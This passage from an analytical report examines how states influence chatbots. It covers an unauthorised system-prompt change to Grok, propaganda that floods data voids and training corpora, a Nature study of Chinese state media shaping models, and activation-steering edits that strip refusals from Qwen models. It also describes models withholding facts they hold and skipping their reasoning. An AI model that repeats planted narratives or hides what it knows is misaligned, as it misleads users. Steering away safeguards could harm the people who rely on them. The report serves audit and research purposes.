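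The episode also illustrates how little effort it takes to change a chatbot through its system prompt, since one person with access changed its behaviour for everybody. But the instruction was so clumsy that users noticed within hours, and xAI could remove it just as quickly.

### Russian claims in Western chatbots

Because Russia's government can't give orders to the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, it can only influence their models from outside, by filling the web with text that a chatbot may find in a search or learn from in training. Fears about this grew in early 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on fifteen false narratives from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media. The chatbots repeated the narratives in 33% of cases, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33%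 of AI responses in 49 countries*.

Much larger tests have since given lower figures. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a system that automatically generates questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses, or about three from each model per question. Even on questions about narratives the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When a model presented the Kremlin's view of an event, it challenged that view more than half the time.

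NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a smaller test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026, using 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. For each narrative, the testers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading question that assumed the falsehood was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

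The AI summaries above search results did worse. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the falsehoods most of the time, while Google's usually succeeded. NPR also checked ordinary search results, and counted a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By a comparable standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. People who switch from chatbots to search engines for fear of propaganda may therefore be slightly worse off.

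Individual answers vary widely. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about such a petition in a separate audit, Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim and cited a site from a fake-news network reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. Chinese chatbots did worse on such claims. NewsGuard tested seven of them on ten false pro-China claims in August 2026, and they failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

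Researchers have published much less about chatbots built in Russia or the Gulf states, whose governments have more direct power over developers. NPR included the Russian search engine Yandex in its test but could not assess its AI summaries because Yandex rarely produced any.

### Why the rates differ so much

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published in October 2026 by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers (128 answers each). This figure seems to contradict the reassuring results.

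GDI chose difficult questions by looking for data voids, which are subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media do not. One question was whether Russia had taken control of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Russia had not, so no reputable outlet had reported on it, and a web search returned mostly Russian claims. Greene and Shapiro sampled more broadly from propaganda and news, covering subjects on which a model can usually find a reliable report as well.

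Both results can be right. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred questions about Ukraine falls into a data void, and that chatbots repeat a false claim 70% of the time on those questions and 2% of the time on the rest. The overall rate is 0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.7%. Ordinary users would rarely encounter the problem, but a government that knew where the voids were, or created them, could rely on chatbots to repeat false claims there.

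GDI also counts more kinds of answer as repeating a claim. Claude told GDI's testers that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture of Volnoye, and added that it could find no independent confirmation. This answer is reasonable, but it still repeats the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. These are about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers, well below the headline 70% but still substantial.

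NPR's test is also strict in counting muddled answers as failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed no caution until the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count this answer as a debunk. Google complained that many of the "failed" responses in the test offered useful context and links.

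The wording of a question also matters. Google objected that NPR's queries were "rare" and unlike normal use, which is probably true for users as a whole. But the people most likely to ask why Ukraine bombed the monastery have already seen the false story and believed it, so a leading question is realistic for them.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier tests for using few questions, choosing them by opaque methods and ignoring the uncertainty in models' responses. The small number of questions could make NewsGuard's 33% very imprecise. If all the chatbots tended to succeed or fail together on a given narrative, the test would in effect contain only fifteen observations. The usual 95% margin of error would then be 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 15), or about 24 percentage points, so the true rate for such narratives could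 be from 9% to 57%. With 6,000 independent questions, the margin would be about one point. Greene and Shapiro's real margin must be wider, since many of their questions presumably share a narrative.

Asking a question only once can also mislead testers, because a chatbot's answers can vary. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the answers ranged from no evidence of a Russian takeover to a flat statement that Russia held the village.

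NPR checked the gist of each answer and its main factual statements, so an accurate answer with slanted wording would pass, however large the sample. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026), a study of the Russia-Ukraine war, reports that models that appear neutral on standard factuality tests can still consistently favour one side in their framing, emotional language and choice of place names. Greene and Shapiro's figures are therefore good evidence that leading chatbots rarely endorse Kremlin claims, but weaker evidence that their framing is neutral.

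The low rates for Russia show how hard it is for a government to shape models when it has no power over their developers, so we can infer little about China from them. The Chinese government can require Chinese developers to pass an assessment before they launch a model, and tests of Chinese models have found much higher rates of both refusals and answers shaped to fit official narratives.

### The cases compared

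The table shows what testers observed, what is on record about the state's role, and where the change most likely took place. The last column is partly inference because most of these tests covered only inputs and outputs.

| Case | What testers observed | The state's documented role | Likely point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Pan and Xu) | Refusals of 10–60% in Chinese; some shaped answers | Content rules and security assessments for public services; no known orders about particular answers | Training data or post-training; possibly filters |
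| Five Chinese chatbot services (Ablove and colleagues) | Blocked questions, searches and answers, some of them already written | The same rules | Filters around the model |
| DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen (RSF) | Vanishing text; near-identical official answers | The same rules | An output filter for the vanishing text; unclear for the rest |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI) | Agreement with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English | The same rules | Probably the weights, through training data or post-training |
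| Ten models on political leaders (Oversight Board) | Refusals of 34% for restrictive places, 14% for permissive ones | Local laws against criticism; no known request to developers | Probably the weights, since the cloud filters were off |
| Western chatbots on Kremlin claims (Greene and Shapiro; GDI) | Agreement in under 10% of answers; repetition in about 70% on data voids | State media and aligned websites publish the claims; no known access to the models | Web search results; possibly training data |
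| Grok, May 2025 | Unprompted claims of a "white genocide" | None known; xAI blamed an unauthorised change | System prompt |

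## How state media enters models through training data

A government can influence a model without contacting its developer if enough of the model's training text repeats the government's wording. State media is well placed to supply that text because it is usually free to read, while many independent publishers charge for their articles or block the programs that collect web pages for AI training. Censorship also helps by removing competing accounts in the same language.

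The most thorough evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Five of its six studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. Only study 3 changes what a model learns and then measures the effect on its answers.

| Study | Test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search an open training corpus for the wording of Chinese state media | Descriptive |
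| 2 | Check whether commercial models can complete phrases typical of state media | Descriptive, and indirect |
| 3 | Train an open-weight model on state media | Causal, for that model |
| 4 | Ask commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Causal for the effect of language, correlational for state media |
| 5 | Repeat study 4 with real users' questions | As in study 4 |
| 6 | Compare countries with more and less press freedom | Correlational |

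### Chinese state media in the training text

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of "state-coordinated media", meaning news that the state scripts or selects. One holds 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers ran on instructions from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

They looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages. For each document they counted every sequence of five words, then compared documents using cosine similarity:

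similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two documents' lists of counts. If two documents are equally long and never repeat a sequence, they score 0.2 when they share a fifth of their sequences. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

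About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched state media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. The same method matched only 0.13% of the documents to Chinese Wikipedia.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or Chinese news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still collect the other 88%. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching documents share passages with a state article but do not reproduce all of it.

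OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so in study 2 Waight and colleagues had to rely on what the companies' models could recite. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and had them continue with the most probable tokens. A phrase counted as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one required changing less than 40% of the characters. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

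Some of these phrases are slogans, such as "achieve the Two Upholds", which party documents repeat constantly. A model could learn a slogan from almost anywhere on the Chinese web, so completing one is weak evidence that the model saw a particular state article. Waight and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted news, and the models could reproduce some of those too.

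### Training a model on scripted news

For study 3, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and continued pretraining separate versions of it, each on one of three sets of documents. The first set was news that the Chinese government had scripted. The second was unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted news by subject, date and length. The third was a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English-language data.

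GPT-4o compared answers to 144 questions about China from each version of Llama 2 given extra pretraining with answers from a Llama 2 without it, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra pretraining had no effect, the newly trained model would win about 50% of the comparisons. After 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% when the questions were in Chinese. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 144), or 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. The researchers saved the model only once every 6,400 documents, so fewer articles might have been enough.

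All three sets made the answers more favourable, which suggests that some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with unscripted news on similar events. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

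The experiment shows that scripted news can make a model more favourable to the government that wrote it, and a repeat with Llama 3.1 supports this. Neither experiment shows how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude, so the figure of 6,400 does not apply directly to them. The win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable than another, and it counts a slight difference as much as a reversal. Llama 2 was also trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, with little other Chinese text to balance them. A commercial model would be trained on the same articles among hundreds of millions of Chinese documents.

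### The same question in two languages

If state media has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese, since a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. In study 4, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China, with each question asked once in Chinese and once in English. The researchers translated answers so that each pair was in one language and the assistants could not tell which was which. On average, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

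The human ratings cover only GPT-3.5. Waight and colleagues also used language models to judge four models' answers to a larger set of questions. The judges chose the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

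Study 5 found the same difference with 952 questions about Chinese politics that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in their ChatGPT dataset began with a message about Chinese politics, and nearly half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay.

These two studies show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they can't show why. The cause may be state media in the training data, but the model may also be adapting its answer to what it predicts a Chinese reader would like, or the developer's post-training may have covered English more thoroughly. The larger model in each family showed the bigger difference, which fits both greater memorisation of state media and greater skill at adapting to readers.

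The studies also measure favourability rather than accuracy. They typically asked whether a leader had done more good than harm, or whether a country was a democracy. These questions don't test whether a model gets facts wrong, such as the death toll of the June 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The studies are good evidence that state media shapes answers through framing, but only indirect evidence that it makes models state falsehoods.

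Study 6 extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues put about 134 questions per country to four models, in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, the answers in the national language were more favourable to the country, its leaders and its institutions. The result held when they replaced English with Spanish and when they used other measures of press freedom.

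The comparison fits the theory but does not isolate state media as the cause. Only ten of the 37 countries were in the two worst categories of the press freedom index, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Citizens who fear punishment may write more kindly about their rulers on blogs and forums, whatever state newspapers publish. A free press may also add to the difference by publishing more criticism.

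### What still holds for newer models

The models in the original tests are now old, so the researchers repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on models that were current when the paper came out. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion website, covers nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. They left out any question that a model refused in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for both Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

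DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers differed surprisingly little between Chinese and English. Judges chose its Chinese answer as more favourable only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already very favourable. In English it described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". An auditor who compared only the two languages could mistake DeepSeek, the most slanted of the nine models, for one of the more neutral ones.

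*Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by also comparing different models' answers in the same language. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China is about 40 times the average, so judges would rate its answer as more favourable to China than an average competitor's about 40 times out of 41.

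*Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists in newer models. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state media phrases, though changes in method make the size of the increase uncertain. The newer models were told to continue the phrase without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the scoring software accepted a match anywhere in the text.

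The patterns have lasted into this generation of models, but the researchers did not repeat the pretraining experiment on them, so the causal evidence still comes from the two Llama models.

### Inherited slant and deliberate alteration

An inherited slant is one that a model picks up from ordinary training text, without its developer deciding to favour a government. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been indirect and unintentional. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, also notes that the study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

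A slant alone therefore doesn't prove tampering. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody altered a model to favour Beijing, then finds that its answers about China are more favourable in Chinese. If 99% of altered models and 95% of unaltered ones would show this difference, the finding raises the probability only to about 10.4%. These percentages are invented, but a difference found in all nine of the newer models does little to distinguish altered models from unaltered ones.

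A slant is better evidence of tampering when training data explains it poorly. Slant inherited from state media should be strongest in the language of those media, extend across the many subjects they cover, and look similar in models trained on similar web text. A deliberate change might affect one event but not related subjects, or appear suddenly between two versions of a model. These expectations follow from how state media enters models, but the six studies did not test them as a way to detect tampering. A developer could also hide a deliberate change by training on genuine state media, a method similar to synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses generated texts instead.

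A government may publish large numbers of articles online in the hope that models will learn from them, and a developer who unknowingly collects those articles has not slanted the model on purpose. Chinese developers are a mixed case, because the national standard requires them to filter their training data. A slant in a Chinese model can come from the web, the filter or later training, and auditors can't tell which from the model's answers alone.

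### Tracing an answer to state media

Auditors can search state media for an answer's wording to look for direct evidence that the model inherited it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that makes this easier. It contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, all taken from FineWeb, a family of open training corpora. Each article is labeled with its outlet's name and how far the state controls that outlet.

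State media makes up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages that have little other training text, so auditors looking for inherited slant may do better to test these languages than Chinese or English.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues put state media's share at 0.2%, about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies use different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues count pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues count copied wording wherever it appears. An auditor who searches the new dataset for a phrase may find the original article but will miss many of the copies that a model could have learned from.

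The results also depend on how outlets are labeled. With the 2025 labels applied to every year, the share of English state media pages from outlets under state control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, partly because many independent outlets began to block web crawlers in 2024. The label for the owner of Voice of America changed from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The controlled category also includes both Xinhua and Radio Free Asia, which give very different accounts of China, so a high share doesn't show whose narrative a model is likely to reproduce.

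A match shows that the wording was available in a common corpus, not that a particular model learned it there. The wording may not have come from training. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media as search results, the models' answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. An auditor should therefore switch off web search before attributing the wording to training data.

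### Filtering out Russian state media

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not answer Osmonbekov's questions about these findings, and Meta declined to comment. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how Tilde, a Latvian company, tried to keep state propaganda out of its open-weight model for 34 European languages. They were worried about the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at training data than at human readers.

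Tilde first removed websites on its blacklists, including Russian outlets banned under EU law. It still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so it sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained. It then deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Li and colleagues trace only 1% of Russian web text to state outlets. The corpora are not identical, but the filter probably removed a good deal of text that no state outlet had published.

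Critics can object that this filtering is itself a political choice. Bergmanis and colleagues answer that obeying the bans is "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". That defence applies to the banned websites, although it means that governments drew up part of the list, much as Chinese officials define what developers in China must filter. No law required the second step, in which Tilde deleted documents because of their subject without checking their accuracy. This step could have removed an exiled journalist's report on the war along with the Kremlin's version.

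Tilde defends the second step by arguing that unfiltered Russian text is not neutral either. Russians who publicly oppose the war face up to 15 years in prison, so most of what remains online reflects the state's view. This is a good reason not to treat the Russian web as a fair sample of Russian opinion, but a weaker reason to delete whole subjects, because Tilde could have tried to keep independent Russian reporting and remove only the state's version. Tilde did at least publish what it removed and why, so auditors can allow for the filter when judging the model's answers.

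Bergmanis and colleagues did not test the model for political bias, so it is not yet known whether the filter worked. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda and that the filter may have removed some of the public debate found on Russian forums. To measure the filter's effect, they would have had to train a second model without it. The first took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, and they say the cost ruled out such comparisons.

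## What happens inside models that give official answers

A model that doesn't say what happened in Beijing in June 1989 may never have learned it, or it may contain the facts but not state them. The difference matters because auditors can try to elicit a fact stored in the weights but can't recover one that a developer filtered out of the training text.

Models that give official answers usually seem to contain the facts about famous events. Frank tested GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with 32 English questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. It answered all of them accurately and in detail, including provocative questions about Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused questions on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

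*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in 11.1% of DeepSeek-R1's valid responses, the reasoning included the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them. When researchers made R1 begin its reasoning with "I know this", it recalled details about Tiananmen Square that it normally leaves out, according to Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias*.

These events are hard to filter out because foreign text covers them heavily. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, argue that completely removing a topic or viewpoint from today's enormous training sets is extremely difficult. That is plausible for Tiananmen, but less so for a small-town protest that only a few Chinese websites reported. A filter could remove every account of such a protest, and we can infer little about such cases from the evidence above.

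### Removing a direction

If a model holds the facts, changing its activations might bring them into its answers. Frank tried this by removing the political direction v, the difference between the mean activations on sensitive and control prompts, scaled to length one. If h stands for the activations at one layer, the formula for the edited activations is:

h' = h − α(h · v)v

The formula subtracts the part of h that lies along v, multiplied by α, which sets the strength of the edit. Real layers have thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h · v = 3. With α = 1, the result is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). This removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

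Only α = 1 removes that part exactly. With α = 8, the same example gives (3, 4) − 24 × (1, 0) = (−21, 4), so the first coordinate ends up seven times as far from zero, on the opposite side. Frank tested strengths from 2 to 20 on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Most refusals persisted at 2, they had disappeared at 8, and the text became less coherent at 20. Frank describes the edit as removing a direction, but at these strengths it reverses that part and, above 2, also enlarges it.

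### Recognising a subject and choosing a response

Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* covers nine small open-weight models, with 3.8 to 9.4 billion weights each. Eight come from Chinese developers: four Qwen models, two GLM models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and MiniCPM. The ninth, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, is included for comparison. To test behaviour, Frank paired each sensitive question with one of the same structure about another country. The counterpart to Tiananmen is Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and the counterpart to Xinjiang is the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

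The models' activations reliably distinguish sensitive subjects from others. In eight of the nine models, a probe trained on five sensitive subjects classified prompts about a sixth with an average accuracy of at least 93.8%. However, Frank's control tests show that weaker versions of this test succeed for almost any two subjects.

The models gave very different answers to the same questions in Chinese, however. Human raters labelled the answers of four models, and could give one answer several labels:

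| Model | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Each row covers 32 answers to 16 questions, because Frank asked each question once normally and once with an unrelated direction removed as a control. The differences between models are so large that the small sample hardly matters here.

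Frank explains official answers with a three-stage process. In detection, the model's activations encode that a question concerns a sensitive subject. In routing, a learned link connects that subject to a way of responding. In output, the model gives the response, which may be a refusal, an officially framed answer, an evasion or a factual account. On this view, post-training leaves most of the facts in the weights and changes whether the model includes them in its answer.

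GLM-Z1 fits this account well, since it gave the facts in English and withheld some of them in Chinese. Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, also fits. Probes could identify political prompts from its activations, but it refused none of them in English and about 6% in Chinese. Frank concludes that Yi detects the subject but never acquired the routing. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data, so Yi supports the account only weakly.

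A more basic difficulty is that nobody has observed routing directly. Frank infers routing from how answers change when somebody edits the activations, and infers its absence from a lack of censorship. The account is hard to refute because almost any pattern of answers would fit some kind of routing. Frank calls the account a descriptive framework and accepts that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

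Evasion alone is poor evidence of an official narrative. Phi-4-mini, which Microsoft built, evaded 59% of the Chinese questions. The wording that leads to refusal may be better evidence. The Chinese models that refuse will refuse even neutral questions such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", while Phi refused only provocative prompts, such as one that called Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator.

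### From refusal to official framing in the Qwen family

Frank also compared successive Qwen models on the 16 Chinese questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every answer that was not a refusal on a scale from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score for official framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% (1 of 16) | 4.33 |
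| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% (4 of 16) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

The Qwen3.5 models got the maximum score for official framing, but an auditor who counted only refusals would rank them as the least censored of the four. All four models scored about 1 on the matching questions about other countries, so the high scores do not come from a general tendency to defend governments. Yang and colleagues report a similar shift from refusal to reframing in Chinese models that interpret images.

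The evidence for the change in refusals is weak. If four refusals were spread at random across 32 answers from two models, all four would come from the same model about 10% of the time. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short stock replies that Gemini tagged as resembling refusals. Frank treats the pattern as suggestive and warns that small samples can mislead badly. Frank also warns that AI judges find political evasion two to three times as often as people do, and no human has checked the perfect scores.

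A second screen with 24 prompts showed the same pattern of refusals: 4% for Qwen2.5, 33% for Qwen3 and none for Qwen3.5. The framing score again rose to 5.0, but from 2.62 instead of 4.33. The starting score evidently depends heavily on the prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Refusals fell to zero in Qwen3.5, which came out three months after China's current national standard took effect. But the 2024 version of the standard already had the same 5% limit on refusals, and Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released the following year, refused more often than its predecessor. If the limit did push Alibaba towards shaped answers, the effect was delayed.

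### Does removing the direction restore the truth?

Frank's abstract states that removing the political direction "produces accurate factual output in most models tested". The results are much less impressive than that suggests. In a panel of three models (GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini), human raters sorted 32 answers given normally and 32 given with the direction removed:

| Type of answer | Normal | Direction removed |
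|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 |
| Confabulated (invented or empty content) | 5 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |

A gain of two accurate answers out of 32 could easily be due to chance. There was also little censorship to remove, because in a separate test the three models had refused only five, three and two of 48 prompts before any intervention. Removing the direction ended those refusals, and in the panel it did not obviously make the answers less accurate. Testing DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese would have been much more informative, because it had given no accurate answers in that language, but the panel used the English questions.

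Qwen3-8B, by contrast, confabulated 72% of its answers with the direction removed, and only about 1% were accurate. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the party. Wrong events or wrong dates make up only 59% of the answers, although Frank's text describes the whole 72% that way. The rest of the 72% is generic filler unrelated to the subject. Another 19% of the answers were garbled.

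Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores a subject's sensitivity together with facts about it, so an edit that removes "this is a forbidden subject" also removes "this happened in Beijing in 1989". In support, Frank reports that removing a different direction, related to harmful requests, produced no wrong events in the same model's answers.

But the strength of the edit could be part of the cause. The formula multiplies α by h · v, and questions about Tiananmen probably lie far along the political direction, since Frank used such questions to define it. The same α would push them much further along that direction than along another. Frank's tests began at α = 2, so they don't show what exact removal would have done.

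Frank later repeated the test on new prompts, because the original test used some of the same prompts to choose α and to measure the result. With the direction removed, Qwen refused almost none of the new prompts. But it had refused none of them before the edit, so the repeat can't show that the edit works.

Other attempts on Qwen3-8B look more successful, but their measurements leave that in doubt. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* identifies a direction in the model for alignment with the party. Subtracting it turned a refusal about Tiananmen Square into a more truthful answer and reduced official framing across 30 prompts. But the AI judge scored the answers for ideology and coherence, so a coherent answer with a wrong date could have scored well.

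In a follow-up paper from April, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) also subtracted a political direction from Qwen3-8B's activations. As the subtraction got stronger, refusals on Tiananmen questions fell from 100% to zero, and AI judges labelled the answers under strong subtraction as factual. The judges could choose refusal, evasion, official framing, harmful guidance, incoherence or factual. None of these labels fits a fluent account of the wrong event, so a judge might have labelled an answer about Pearl Harbor "factual".

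García-Ferrero and colleagues reduced what they call refusals in a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, from 92% to 24% on 340 prompts about Chinese politics. They also count state-aligned answers, changes of subject and omissions as refusals, so their 92% can't be compared with Frank's 25% for Qwen3-8B. They regard 24% as complete success, because some of the prompts call for insurrection or other acts that carry severe legal penalties.

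Their steering also lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%, though most of its other scores hardly changed. They did not measure whether the new political answers were correct, and they point out that steering can bring out only what is already in the model.

These results show that editing activations can end refusals and often reduce official framing. The evidence that the resulting answers are accurate is much weaker. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes censorship in DeepSeek-R1 as neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor the model's fixed essence. The same seems true of Qwen3-8B. An auditor who removes a direction can't assume the next answer is honest and still has to check it against independent evidence.

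### Which components carry the decision

In the follow-up, Frank also looks for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn the recognition of a sensitive subject into a refusal. The attention mechanism in each layer consists of several heads, and Qwen3-8B has 1,152 in total. Frank used 24 pairs of matched questions to narrow the search to ten heads, and 120 pairs to test those ten. One pair is "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall.

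Frank tested the heads one at a time by swapping each head's activations between the two questions in a pair. If a head helps to trigger the refusal, giving it the Berlin Wall activations during the Tiananmen question should make an ordinary answer more probable, and the reverse swap should make an ordinary answer to the Berlin Wall question less probable.

One head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, showed the clearest effect in both directions. It attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive questions and to punctuation on the matched questions. Later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, strengthen the signal towards refusal. When Frank switched off the gate, five of the six later heads tested contributed less.

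The gate, a single attention head, has a tiny effect. The ordinary answer was more probable for one question than for the other, and replacing the gate's activations closed only 1.1% of that gap. The reverse swap opened 0.3% of it. The effect is probably not due to chance, since none of 10,000 random rearrangements of the data produced one as strong. But switching off the gate would probably not change what users see. Frank swapped only ten heads, so a more important one may exist, and the feed-forward networks also contribute about 23% of the direct signal.

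Refusal seems just as spread out in the larger Qwen model. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the ten largest numbers in their steering vector made up 1.9% of its total magnitude. A developer would struggle to remove censorship by editing a single component, and an auditor is unlikely to find it in one place.

The follow-up also shows that censorship can be narrow. Frank asked Qwen3-8B eight questions on each of 15 political subjects. The model refused all eight about Tiananmen Square, one about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and none about the other 13 subjects. AI judges labelled half of the answers on Tibet as officially framed, and every answer on Hong Kong, the origins of Covid, the Cultural Revolution, the South China Sea and the one-child policy as factual. The average refusal rate of 7.5% doesn't show that the model refused every question on one subject.

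In the March paper, a direction found from Tiananmen prompts removed nearly all refusals on that subject, but one found from prompts on eight subjects reduced refusals only from about 24% to 18%. Averaging over eight subjects probably dilutes whatever is specific to each. Auditors who look for a single censorship direction could miss a change that affects only one event.

A direction found in one model is also of little use in another. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, refusals fell only from five to four out of 48. The two models' directions were almost exactly at right angles, but this is weak evidence that the models handle politics differently. Separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so their directions would probably look unrelated even if both models handled politics in the same way.

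### Skipped reasoning in DeepSeek's models

Cyberey and Evans found another form of censorship, which they call "thought suppression", in three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On sensitive subjects, these models often leave their written reasoning blank and go straight to the answer.

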